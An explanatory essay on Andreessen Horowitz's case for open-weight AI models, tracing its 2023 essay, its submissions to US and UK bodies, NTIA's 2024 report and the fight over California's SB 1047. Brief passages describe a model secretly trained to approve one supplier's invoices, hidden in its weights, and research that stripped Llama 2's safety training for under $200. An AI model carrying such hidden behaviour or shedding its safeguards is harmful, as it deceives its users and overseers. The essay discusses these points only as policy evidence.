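# Andreessen Horowitz's case that open-weight AI is vital to startups and competition

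## Open-weight models and Andreessen's 2023 argument

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is an American venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. Since 2023 its partners have argued that AI models that anyone can download are vital to startups, because a small company can build on them without depending on the few firms that own the most capable systems. They argue that laws regulating how developers build models would remove this option and leave the market to those firms. The firm has made this case in essays, submissions to governments and fights over legislation, and since 2025 it has put more emphasis on competition with China.

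An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, a newsletter essay on the vocabulary of openness, puts the count at billions, and at trillions for the largest models. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets users send requests to the model over the internet, on the owner's terms.

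"Open source" is an older and stricter term than "open weight." Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* defines it, for software, by four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share. The freedom to study is the hard one to provide for AI, because the weights alone do not reveal the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for. People at a16z still often call open-weight models "open source." This loose usage matters little for the argument about competition, because a startup can run and alter a model without seeing its training data.

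### One startup, two ways to get a model

A hypothetical six-person company sells importers a tool for catching errors in freight invoices. If it rents a closed model, it pays for every page the model reads and needs no servers of its own, but its customers' invoices pass through the model owner's machines. The owner can also raise the price, withdraw the version the product relies on, or release a competing invoice checker.

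The company can instead download an open-weight model and run it on machines rented by the hour. The model is free, but the company pays for the machines and for someone to look after them. It can also fine-tune the model by briefly continuing its training on, say, forty thousand old invoices with the errors marked, for a small fraction of the original training cost. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) told the US government that this was a distinct benefit of open models, since developers can adapt them to large private datasets without sharing the data.

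Many small companies would probably pay a hosting firm to run an open-weight model for them. No host owns the weights, so several can sell the same model, and a customer can switch hosts without rebuilding its product.

Regulatory capture happens when established firms shape rules to shield themselves from new competitors. In this example, it would be a law, promoted by the owners of closed models, under which nobody could afford to publish weights. Marginal risk is the risk that open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. The downloadable model adds little if a fraudster can forge an invoice just as well with a photo editor, but it adds more if the fraudster can strip out safeguards that the owner of a closed model would have kept in force. In Andreessen Horowitz's podcast episode *Making the Most of Open Source AI*, a speaker applied this reasoning to dangerous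 information, asking how much extra risk a model brings when people can find the same information elsewhere. The speaker suggested that regulation might aim at uses further downstream instead of "the actual raw model".

### What a16z owns

Andreessen Horowitz has invested in developers of both open and closed models. In 2023 it led a funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. It has also invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which keep their leading models closed. Its largest recent gains came from companies that build products on other companies' models.

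In June 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, signed a $60 billion all-stock deal to buy the maker of the coding tool Cursor (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (Bonifacic, 2026) says the aim was to strengthen xAI. In August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a gateway that gives developers access to more than 400 models from over 80 providers and lets them send each request to the most suitable one. Neither company disclosed the price. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites press reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion, for a company that investors had valued at about $1.3 billion earlier in the year. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* estimates that the two deals are worth over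 $8 billion to a16z. The firm made more than fifty times its money on OpenRouter alone in two years, according to Dotan (2026) in *A16z's Martin Casado*.

These holdings do not all benefit from the same policy. An expensive closed model benefits OpenAI's shareholders but hurts a company that has to pay for it. Almost all of the holdings, however, would do better with few rules on building models, and a16z spends accordingly. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a critical survey of the firm's portfolio, Johnston (2026) reports that the firm has spent tens of millions of dollars on AI policy and helped launch a $100 million political fund.

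### "Why AI Will Save the World"

The campaign's founding text is *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), published in June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. It addresses five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs, deepen inequality, and help bad people do bad things. Andreessen dismisses the first four but accepts the fifth, which he proposes to address with existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI. He argues that banning AI would be futile because it consists of mathematics and code that are already everywhere, including in open-source versions "proliferating by the day".

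Andreessen explains the demand for AI regulation with an account that the economist Bruce Yandle gave in 1983, with Prohibition as the model. "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country, while "bootleggers" stood to make a fortune if legal sales stopped. In AI, the Baptists are people who truly fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more as members of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that regulation protects from startups and open source. Andreessen writes that the bootleggers win because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. As evidence, he cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, saying that reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail" but the same banks are now much larger.

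That example supports his argument less than he suggests. American banking had been consolidating since the 1980s, and large banks absorbed failing ones during the crisis, so the growth of large banks after 2010 does not show that the Act was the cause. A better example was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a Senate hearing three weeks before the essay appeared that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. That proposal roughly fits Andreessen's account of bootleggers, though Altman's statement at the same hearing that the rules should not slow down small companies or open source does not.

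The bootlegger charge can also be applied to Andreessen. He counts anyone with a salary or grant for raising alarm about AI as a probable bootlegger, but the scholar Alan Jacobs, in margin notes on a copy of the essay, objected that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although he grows richer the more AI succeeds. Ben Thompson opened that summer's Stratechery interview, *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, by explaining that he mostly avoided venture capitalists because they tend to promote their own investments. Andreessen jokingly replied that Thompson's other guests did the same. These objections don't settle whether Andreessen is right. He himself grants that it is not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that applies to criticism of him too.

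Andreessen's essay ends with a plan in which big AI companies build as fast as they can but get no protection from competition. Startups would face no obstacles and get no government help, and he argues that even where they fail, their presence will push the big companies to do better. He wants "no regulatory barriers" of any kind for open source, because it should compete with companies large and small, and even when it loses, students everywhere can learn from it. These reasons are more modest than the ones a16z gave later.

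Andreessen writes that the "single greatest risk" is that China achieves global dominance in AI and the West does not, because the Chinese Communist Party intends to use AI to control its population and to export the method. He wants American and Western AI to dominate everywhere, "ultimately inside China itself". He does not connect this goal to his support for open source, and the two are in tension because a Chinese laboratory can download published weights as easily as a Californian startup can. The essay does provide the basis for an answer, which is that if nobody can contain the technology, withholding it gains little and only speed matters. But that depends on how much a rival learns from published weights, and Andreessen offers no evidence on this.

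### The argument, step by step

Andreessen asserts that open source and startups discipline the large companies. He does not spell out how. Put together from the essay and the firm's wider case, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Free weights cut the cost of entering the market, because a startup does not have to train a model or pay an owner's margin.
2. The startup can modify the model and can change supplier, so no owner has it at their mercy.
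3. With more companies able to enter and to leave, rivalry pushes prices down.
4. Rules on model developers add fixed costs that only large firms can bear, so such rules undo all of the above.

Open weights spare a startup the cost of training a model but not the cost of running it, so the saving on entry is easy to overstate. Suppose the invoice company would pay a closed model's owner $3 per million tokens (the word fragments in which providers bill), and that a server able to run an open model costs $6,000 a month however busy it is. The server is cheaper only above 6,000 ÷ 3 = 2,000 million tokens a month. Both prices are invented, but in general self-hosting saves money only at high volume, and a new company has little volume. Hosting firms reduce this problem by sharing one server among many customers. In a Mozilla survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named the cost of infrastructure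 and computing as an obstacle to using open models, more than named any other obstacle. Evidence is therefore needed to show how much market entry free weights bring about.

A startup can modify a model if it has the weights and a licence that permits changes. It does not need open weights to switch from one model owner to another, since OpenRouter's customers can also switch between closed models through the same gateway. But open weights let it change hosts while keeping the same model, including any fine-tuning, and no owner can withdraw that model.

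Textbook economics holds that competition lowers prices. How much open models lower them depends on whether those models are good enough to replace closed ones in the work that customers pay for, and only market data can answer that. In his section on inequality, Andreessen also describes a second route to low prices. He argues that the makers of any technology cut prices out of greed, to reach the largest possible market, and gives the free chatbots of Microsoft and Google as examples. If competition among a few large companies is enough to lower prices, open weights are helpful to startups but not vital.

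Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A bill of $2 million a year takes 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. The invoice company does not develop models, however, so a rule on developers affects it only if the law treats fine-tuning as development or if the developer of the model it uses stops publishing weights. That developer would not necessarily stop, because firms that can afford to train large models and give them away can often afford lawyers too. A large developer can absorb the cost of paperwork, but no publisher of weights, whatever its size, can fulfil a duty to control what strangers do with a model after release. This step of the argument therefore has to be checked against the text of each law.

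### Does openness spread power?

David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker made a different criticism in "Open (For Business)", an August 2023 paper, arguing that freely available weights do not change who holds power. According to a summary that Aalborg University gives its students, even the most open AI systems fail to ensure democratic access because a few companies hold the computing power, preparing data is expensive, and corporations have taken over the language of openness for their own ends. The paper's examples include PyTorch and TensorFlow, free toolkits from Meta and Google with which outside developers learn to build things that fit those companies' systems. The large firms also own much of the distribution, meaning the phones, office software and cloud services through which most customers encounter AI.

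The Open Markets Institute (OMI), an American anti-monopoly group, said that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together held two-thirds of the world's cloud computing market, and that Nvidia held 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run AI. The criticism also has some historical support. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, Research*, part of a US government report on open weights, notes that today's dominant technology companies grew up in an era that embraced open-source software, and that investing in open models can be a good business strategy for a large firm in ways that further concentrate the market.

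The best reply is that the invoice company doesn't need any of these things to be widely distributed. It needs only a modest amount of computing power at a price it can pay, which it can get even while three firms own most of the world's supply. The data that sets its product apart is its customers' old invoices, which Google does not have. It finds importers by calling them. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* describes startups in coding and law that already use open models every day because they cannot afford what Anthropic and OpenAI charge. On this view, Widder, West and Whittaker are right that open weights will not produce a new rival to Google in training models, but this does not affect the invoice company's prospects.

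I think the reply succeeds for entry and is weaker on what happens afterwards.

Tech Policy Press' *NTIA's Balanced Approach Supporting Open Foundation Models While Tackling AI Misuse* grants that open weights may make the market for applications competitive, but warns that concentration elsewhere may cancel the benefit. A cloud provider can raise its prices until it collects most of what the startup saved on the model. A large software company can add invoice checking to a product that importers already have. New weights come from the few developers who can afford to train them, and these developers may stop giving them away.

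Cursor, a young company without its own chips or cloud, entered a market alongside Microsoft and was worth $60 billion within a few years. It relied largely on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its buyer owned a lab that develops closed models. Its rise is evidence that startups can enter at the application layer, but poor evidence that they need open weights to do so.

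## The case put to governments, 2023 to mid-2024

Within months of Andreessen's essay, a16z was taking its case to officials in Washington and London. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings with invited experts. Andreessen attended the October meeting on innovation. Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, submitted a written statement to the 6 December meeting on risk and "doomsday scenarios".

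Between those meetings the firm wrote to President Biden about the executive order he had signed on 30 October, which obliged developers of the largest models to report to the government and commissioned a study of open weights. The letter was public by 3 November, when one of its signatories summarised its objections to the order's "broad definitions" in *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023). The other signatories included the heads of Replit, Shopify and Mistral, according to the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper.

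The firm also sent evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was studying large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The date of this submission is uncertain. The committee's call for evidence ran until September 2023, according to Holyrood's *The puzzle of generative AI policymaking*. But *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* places the submission after the letter to Biden. That article is from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a 2025 book by the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

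The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, conducted the study that Biden commissioned, and a16z filed a comment with the agency on 27 March 2024. In an August letter about a California bill, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) cited this comment to support the claim that open models lower barriers to entry, increase competition and reduce bias. According to the summary in Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the firm also urged NTIA to distrust general claims about the risks of open models, especially those from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition".

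### One text for two governments

In his Senate statement, *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, Casado (2023) gave four reasons for protecting open-source AI: public scrutiny makes it secure, restrictions would hand the market to large companies, academics need it, and America must stay ahead of China. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* to the House of Lords repeats whole passages of the statement with America changed to Britain. Hasty editing left in the claim that it was "not hyperbole to assert that America's AI leadership is crucial", followed by the claim that Britain's place as a technological beacon was a matter of national security.

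The swap exposes a problem in the argument about China. According to both versions, a country's gains from AI depend "critically" on whether companies inside that country develop it. If so, a British startup that builds on an American or French model does little for Britain, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's claim that downloadable models benefit whoever builds on them. Casado also argued that heavy regulation would cede leadership to China, but he did not discuss what Chinese developers gain from American weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) later considered both the benefits and the risks to the United States of foreign developers using American models. These developers may not build their own models, which spreads American influence, but they can also skip the cost of training, which weakens American controls on chip exports.

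Casado warned of regulatory capture, saying that licensing would produce rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit". He had some grounds for this, since Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told Congress that he supported licensing by an independent body, as the Press Herald reported, and Altman had suggested licences too. Casado headed this part of his statement "Prohibition of Open Source AI", but Biden's order did not prohibit open-source AI. Its reporting duty began at 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, a scale that no model was then known to have reached, and a16z feared the rules that might follow.

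Ben Horowitz raised that fear in Washington in early 2024. In an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), he called parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" and said that a FLOP threshold was too hard to enforce. He also blamed his own side for being too quiet in the first round.

Large companies were less united against open models than a16z's regulatory capture argument implies. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, signed the letter to Biden. Google told NTIA that open models make it easier for organisations of all sizes to compete, and Microsoft asked for policies that support a healthy open-source ecosystem. Such comments commit a company to little, and it can praise open models in general while lobbying for rules that burden them. Still, a16z's warning about self-interested rivals fits some large AI companies much better than others.

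The simplest argument was about universities. Casado wrote that they cannot afford to train large language models, so without open ones their researchers would have no part in the field. Figures cited by NTIA support him, since Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, when leading universities had hundreds. But open weights only partly solve the problem, because they let a university study a model without giving it the computing power to train a rival.

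### Reading code and reading weights

Casado drew his security argument from ordinary software. He wrote that when code is public, "thousands, if not millions, of eyes pore over each line" and find the flaws, which makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary".

This argument is somewhat persuasive for software, because programmers write source code for people to read as well as for machines to run. Suppose the invoice company's program contains a line that approves any bill under $500 without checking it. A reviewer can find the line, see what it does and correct it, and everyone who installs the new version gets the correction.

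Training produces a model's weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs improve, and none of the numbers comes with a label. If someone had trained the company's model to approve every invoice from one supplier, no line in the file would contain that instruction. The behavior would probably be spread across many numbers that also affect other outputs, and a million people could look through them without noticing it. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. Developers often also publish the code that runs a model, which people can read, but it reveals very little about how the model will behave.

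Casado addressed this difficulty in one sentence, writing that although advocates of safety rules often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, recent advances by the industry "have now solved this problem". The letter to Biden and the Lords evidence contained nearly the same sentence, with "resolved" in place of "solved". All three concluded that this ensured the integrity of open-source models, but none named an advance that had solved the problem.

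The claim was false. Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what the numbers inside a model are doing. He replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was wrong, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". According to If Anyone Builds It, Casado admitted when pressed that it was untrue. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed the letter, said that he "hadn't proofread" it and that the claim was "clearly incorrect", though he did not care much about the issue. These concessions come second-hand, from opponents of the firm. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, neither a16z nor any signatory has corrected the claim with either government.

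The same two critics admired a demonstration that shows what interpretability could do at the time. By late 2024, researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and had used another AI to summarise the results in English. They then asked the model whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it chose 9.11. Some of the neurons most active at the word "bigger" were related to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In dates and verses, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

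This was a real diagnosis, but it took a clever new method to find a mistake that a programmer could have traced in a few minutes in a short piece of ordinary code. By late 2026 researchers could attach a plausible meaning to many individual units inside a language model, but they still could not inspect a set of weights and certify that the model would behave well.

Without the black-box claim, Casado has no support for saying that public scrutiny makes regulation unnecessary. A weaker version of the security argument remains, because outsiders with the weights can run experiments that the owner of a closed model may not allow. Transluce could do its work because Meta had published Llama. NTIA concluded that most useful testing requires access to the weights, though exhaustive testing requires more. The correction strengthens the academic argument, because if nobody understands these systems,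 there is more reason to let many people study them. The regulatory capture argument concerns markets and legislation, and the China argument concerns rivalry between states, so neither depends on whether anyone can interpret a model.

The error damaged a16z's credibility. The firm had told a president and a parliament, and one of its partners had told the Senate, that a scientific question was settled when the researchers working on it considered it far from resolved.

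### The case against release

Opponents worried mainly about users who want a model to do harm, and the comparison with software fails in a second way for these users. When volunteers fix a flaw in open-source software, honest users install the fix, but someone who wants the dangerous version of a model can keep it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told senators in July 2023 that AI tools could already fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He warned that within two or three years they might fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also testified at the hearing, which was published as the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023).

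A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot enforce its safeguards. NTIA cited research in which a team stripped the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its performance. Publication also cannot be undone. Once Mistral had released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central owner, no company or court could have recalled every copy. The owner of a closed model can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair weak safeguards. OpenAI told NTIA that it had been able to disrupt hackers linked to foreign states who were using ChatGPT, partly because it controlled access. NTIA also concluded from this that such hackers may use closed models even when open ones are available.

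The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) urged the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took a middle position. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), he accepted that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source software but insisted that the two differ in important ways.

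Amodei's warning was a forecast, and a16z could fairly reply that nobody had shown the harm. In July 2024 NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons beyond what people could find on the internet. It added that information may not be the main obstacle, since making a pathogen also takes laboratory skill and equipment. But the lack of demonstrated harm is a weak answer to the argument that release is irreversible, because a developer cannot take back open weights if a later model does prove dangerous.

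### What the Lords and NTIA concluded

The Lords committee reported first, on 2 February 2024. It said the British government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, and it warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Research Live's *UK 'too focused on safety' in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024) quotes the committee's concern that a few firms could "rapidly consolidate control of a critical market and stifle new players".

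Much of this could have come from Casado, but that does not show that a16z persuaded the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Its members heard 41 experts and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence. They also questioned witnesses from Mozilla.ai and Hugging Face, both of which work on open models, at a session about open and closed systems. The committee did not adopt the firm's whole position, since it also wanted action on near-term security and social risks.

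NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024 and advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. Axios listed startups, Meta and IBM among the winners and Google and OpenAI among the losers. a16z was again one of many commenters. NTIA had received 332 comments, and the report's main text does not mention the firm. Stanford and Princeton researchers, Mozilla, Microsoft and Meta, among others, supported judging open models by their marginal risk.

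NTIA turned that idea into a test with three conditions. A risk counted as marginal only if:

1. it was greater with open weights than with closed models of the same class;
2. it was greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines;
3. it came from future releases, over and above what people could already do with published weights.

The third condition applied to proposals to restrict release, because a restriction cannot affect weights that are already public.

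Political deepfakes illustrate the first condition. People were already making them with closed models, so NTIA judged that large open models might not make the problem substantially worse. But it found that open models had increased the harm from sexual images of children and non-consenting adults beyond what closed models or older tools allowed, because anyone could retrain a model on a few pictures and produce unlimited images. The models used for this were small. One of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters. Biden's order concerned models with tens of billions, so restricting only large models would not have reduced the best-documented harm.

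The report supported open weights less than its headline suggested. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting large open models or to rule out restrictions, and it did not conclude that the models were safe. It admitted that its own test made such evidence hard to get in time. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof of a new danger might arrive only after release.

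NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, the government has until open models catch up to decide what to do. NTIA called this period the "policymaking runway". The Center for AI Policy estimated the runway at about a year and a half, and another commenter at six months to a year. Meta replied that nobody could give a general figure.

NTIA set no thresholds for action, but it sketched how they might work. In one illustration, a person with a specialised master's degree can make a weapon with an AI model's help, using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restriction. In that case, NTIA said, the government should consider restricting either that class of model or the materials. It left the choice to later experts and did not examine in detail which laws would permit such limits. It also noted the argument that the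 First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

NTIA accepted a16z's competition argument as it applied to startups that build products. But it doubted that open weights would much affect the market for the most advanced models, and it warned that they could make competition look stronger than it was. Monitoring would cost money, and NTIA expected the burden to be heaviest for smaller companies. It also conceded that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

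## The Little Tech Agenda and the campaign against SB 1047, 2024

In May 2024, while NTIA was still working on its report, The Wall Street Journal published an article by Casado and Katherine Boyle, another a16z general partner. They were responding to a new board that would advise the Department of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure. None of its 22 members came from a startup, and the smallest organisation represented was worth about $1 billion. Casado and Boyle saw this as a sign that Big Tech was turning defence agencies against open source, and wrote that the true purpose of AI regulation was to suppress open-source innovation and deter startups.

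In the article, Casado and Boyle also extended the firm's theory of regulatory capture. They argued that large companies can safely praise open models because they know the rules will start to apply once an open model becomes a competitive threat. That would explain the friendly comments Google and Microsoft had just sent to NTIA. It also makes the theory hard to test, since a company's support for open models becomes as suspicious as its opposition. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said the board's mission was not about business development, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that such a board needs the companies that will supply the AI, but neither point explains why startups had no seat.

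Casado and Boyle called startups "little tech", and on 5 July the firm's founders used the name for a political programme. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and promised to fight it "with all of our resources". The firm would support politicians who supported Little Tech, oppose those who opposed it, and work in good faith with those in between, regardless of their party or other positions.

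The founders cited low productivity growth since the 1970s as evidence of regulatory capture. Capture is only one of many possible causes, and a month later the firm's own chief legal officer wrote that American technology companies had long been free to develop products "largely unfettered by regulation". He was writing about SB 1047, a California bill that became the first big test of the Little Tech Agenda.

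### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Legislators amended it ten times, according to LegiScan's list of versions, so a description of the bill from June could be out of date by August.

The bill imposed duties on developers of "covered models". A new model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million. No public model was that large, and an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) put the most advanced at roughly a tenth of that scale.

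Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that specified tests. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable.

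The table compares the July text, from LegiScan's copy of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with the California Legislature's final text (2024).

| | Text of 3 July | Final text, after the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version of a covered model | Covered from 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered from 3 × 10^25 FLOP if the computing also cost over $10 million |
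| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Shutdown | Training, a covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Training, and only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Annual report | Certification under penalty of perjury | Unsworn statement |
| Fine of up to 10% of the training computing cost, 30% for repeats | For any violation from 2026 | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
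| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

### Would it have covered startups?

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview that a16z published on 19 June, Anjney Midha, then a general partner at the firm, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and predicted that most startups would have to leave California (Midha, 2024). Wiener replied on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that the bill covered only large labs (Wiener, 2024). On 2 August, a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, answered for the firm that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million. His evidence was that many of them had raised more than that from investors.

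A startup spends only part of the money it raises on training its main model. Suppose it has raised $150 million and spends $50 million on staff and data, $40 million on serving customers and $30 million on experiments. That leaves $30 million for training. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations in that time, the money buys 15 million hours, or about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than a quarter of the computing threshold, and $30 million is less than a third of the cost threshold. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would cost about $139 million, nearly everything the company had raised. But Wiener's claim was also too sweeping, because the test was based on spending on a model, not the size of the company. A startup that spent $139 million on one training run would have been a covered developer.

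Midha complained that nobody knew whether training costs included salaries or data. The bill's text that day counted only the cost of computing, at average cloud prices.

Midha also argued that as algorithms became more efficient, the fixed threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models". Greater efficiency would have had the opposite effect, because developers could build equally capable models with less computing. If a model took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and $200 million of computing to train, the bill would cover it. If better methods let a competitor match it two years later with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the competitor's model would fall below the threshold. Cheaper chips would also have taken models out of the bill's scope, since a training run of 10^26 FLOP that cost only $80 million would fall below the bill's cost threshold. Midha's argument did fit earlier drafts, which covered models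 expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP, but the bill no longer used that wording by June.

The bill could have covered more models as training budgets grew. Ramaswamy cited an estimate that the computing used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer using 3 × 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 within a year. But he also wrote that three existing models exceeded "this threshold": Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, GPT-4. He was using the threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. Developers had trained those three from scratch, so the 10^26 limit applied to them.

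Ramaswamy was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but the computing threshold was still far out of an ordinary startup's reach. If the invoice company fine-tuned a model of 400 billion parameters on 40,000 invoices of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 10^20 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The threshold was some 300,000 times higher.

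From 2027, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have set both computing thresholds. The $100 million minimum protected small developers of new models, but companies that fine-tuned existing models had no similar protection, so the office could in principle have lowered their threshold far enough to cover startups. Ramaswamy had warned about the office's discretion, and this gap was real. The August amendments closed it with the $10 million minimum.

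He was wrong to write that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill called a modified copy a "covered model derivative", but it placed the duties on the developer, meaning whoever had trained the original or fine-tuned it beyond the threshold. A startup that modified a downloaded model below that threshold would have had no duties as a developer, and the original developer would have had to account for the risks of the startup's version.

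Midha's charge of capture also fits badly with the opposition to the bill from Meta, Google and Microsoft. All three sent legislators long letters about it, and Google predicted that it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. However, Anthropic, which sells closed models, offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it.

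### Perjury and shutdown

Midha said that founders would risk jail because of what "downstream users" did with their models. No version of the bill made developers criminally liable for someone else's misuse. Under the version current when he spoke, developers could claim an exemption from most duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that a planned model would lack hazardous capabilities. The introduction to the interview wrongly presents this certificate as compulsory. An honest mistake did not count as a violation if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other rules.

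Later in June, legislators removed the exemption, under which developers had to judge a model that did not yet exist. They replaced it with a requirement that a senior officer of every covered developer sign an annual certification under penalty of perjury. Wiener said that only a deliberate lie is perjury, and Ramaswamy conceded that this was "generally correct". Ramaswamy's objection was narrower and better than Midha's. Officers would have to swear to forecasts, such as the risk that a safety protocol might fail, and their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger. A regulator would have learned little from such lists. The August amendments replaced the sworn certification with an ordinary statement.

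Wiener also misdescribed the bill when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The version current that day also allowed action over an imminent threat, and it did not require any harm for a fine. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the fine could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

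Wiener and Ramaswamy disagreed about whether SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down models that had left their possession. Wiener wrote that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that it did not. Ramaswamy pointed out that the words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to covered models themselves, and he concluded that the duty extended to every covered model, wherever it was. His conclusion went too far, because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty did not extend to a copy on a stranger's server. But the drafting was less clear than Wiener claimed, and in August legislators added the missing words for covered models.

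### Copies in other people's hands

The bill threatened companies that use open weights mainly through its effect on the developers that publish them. The July text required those developers to give reasonable assurance that neither their models nor any derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But unlike the owner of a closed model, they cannot monitor, shut down or guarantee the safety of copies that other people hold and modify.

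Under SB 1047, a model's original developer remained responsible for fine-tuned versions until someone else's fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the computing needed for a new model to be covered by the bill. OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour starts to change after about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning. According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The Assembly committee supported the bill, but wrote in its analysis that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across that whole range of fine-tuning.

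Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) made the same objection to Wiener, although all three said they favoured effective AI regulation. EleutherAI is a research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing them. The three organisations wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They objected in particular to the demand for tests that would give assurance about derivatives other people had yet to create.

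A publisher of weights also earns nothing directly from most of the people who download them, so even a modest legal risk may outweigh the benefit of release. Meta said that developers would publish less if they feared being held responsible for every use. If Meta had stopped releasing weights, the invoice company would have lost access to Meta's future models, even though the bill did not cover the company.

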